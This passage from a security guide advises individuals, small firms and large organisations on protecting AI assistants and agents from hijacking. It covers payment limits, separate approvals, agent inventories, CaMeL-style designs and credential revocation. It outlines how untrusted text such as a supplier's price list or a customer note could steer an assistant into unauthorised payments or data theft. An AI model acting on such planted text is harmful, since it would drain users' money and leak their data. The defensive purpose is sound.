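The weakest assumption is that the folder contains only trusted files. If she downloads a supplier's price list and saves it there, the fifth session has one source of untrusted text and three places to make changes, which adds three pairs and brings the total to 6. If she also counts the cloud console as a way out, that adds three data-theft paths, bringing their total to 6 as well. A customer's note in the payment service could have the same effect as the price list.

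Downloads should therefore go into a folder that this session cannot open. Source code needs the same care, since a project may include packages written by strangers.

### Priorities for an individual

Individuals get the most protection by connecting fewer services to the assistant. It rarely needs access to a bank account, and a person who wants help with spending can export a statement and share that instead. If a payment connection is necessary, the user should set a low limit at the bank or card company and approve payments in the bank's own app on a phone. A limit set in the assistant is weaker because someone who takes over the assistant account may be able to change it.

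Mail is the next account to protect, because an attacker can use it to get into others. It should have a second sign-in step on a separate device, and the assistant should need approval to send, share or permanently delete anything. Routine reading can go ahead without approval, which keeps prompts rare enough for the user to read. Web research should be done in a conversation with no connectors to private data. Removing extensions that the user no longer needs costs nothing and leaves fewer programs that can read the keys stored on the computer.

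### Priorities for a small firm

A small firm should protect its money before it builds a monitoring system. The assistant may prepare a payment, but a person should approve it in the bank's system, and a second person should approve anything above a set amount. Neither approval should pass through the assistant or an account it can open. Someone should call the supplier to confirm any change of bank details.

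The payment limit has to cover the daily total as well as each payment. With a $500 limit per payment and no daily limit, a hijacked assistant could send $10,000 in 20 payments. A daily limit of $500 would cap the loss at $1,500 from Friday through Sunday.

The firm should then do four things that need little specialist knowledge:

- turn on the list of approved extensions;
- block the assistant from sending mail for staff who only need drafts;
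- give coding assistants keys to a test account with a spending cap;
- choose two people who can disable the cloud keys, so that one can act when the other is away.

Separate sessions are worth the trouble for the few employees who can reach payments or live servers. For other staff, the added safety may not justify the lost time.

### Priorities for a large organisation

A large organisation can manage controls that would overwhelm the developer's firm, but it first has to know which agents it has. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory that lists each agent's owner, purpose and access. It also suggests asking what most serious action each agent could complete before another independent decision is made. By that test, an agent that can change a single supplier's bank details may be more urgent than one that can draft a thousand emails.

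The organisation should enforce limits in the systems that carry out an agent's actions. The payment system should apply thresholds and require a second approver whose account the agent cannot use. The code host should stop an agent from merging its own changes. Agents that review strangers' code should have no publishing credentials. Connectors should go through a central gateway that keeps new actions disabled until someone reviews them.

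Designs such as CaMeL make most sense for agents that read outside content and act without supervision, especially if they repeat the same few tasks. Requiring the planner to write its program in advance is less limiting when the task is fixed, and the organisation running the agent has staff who can maintain the rules.

Security staff also need to be able to stop an agent and revoke its credentials at any hour, in an order they have planned. OpenAI recommends rehearsing responses to a compromised connector and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before an organisation gives agents broad autonomy.
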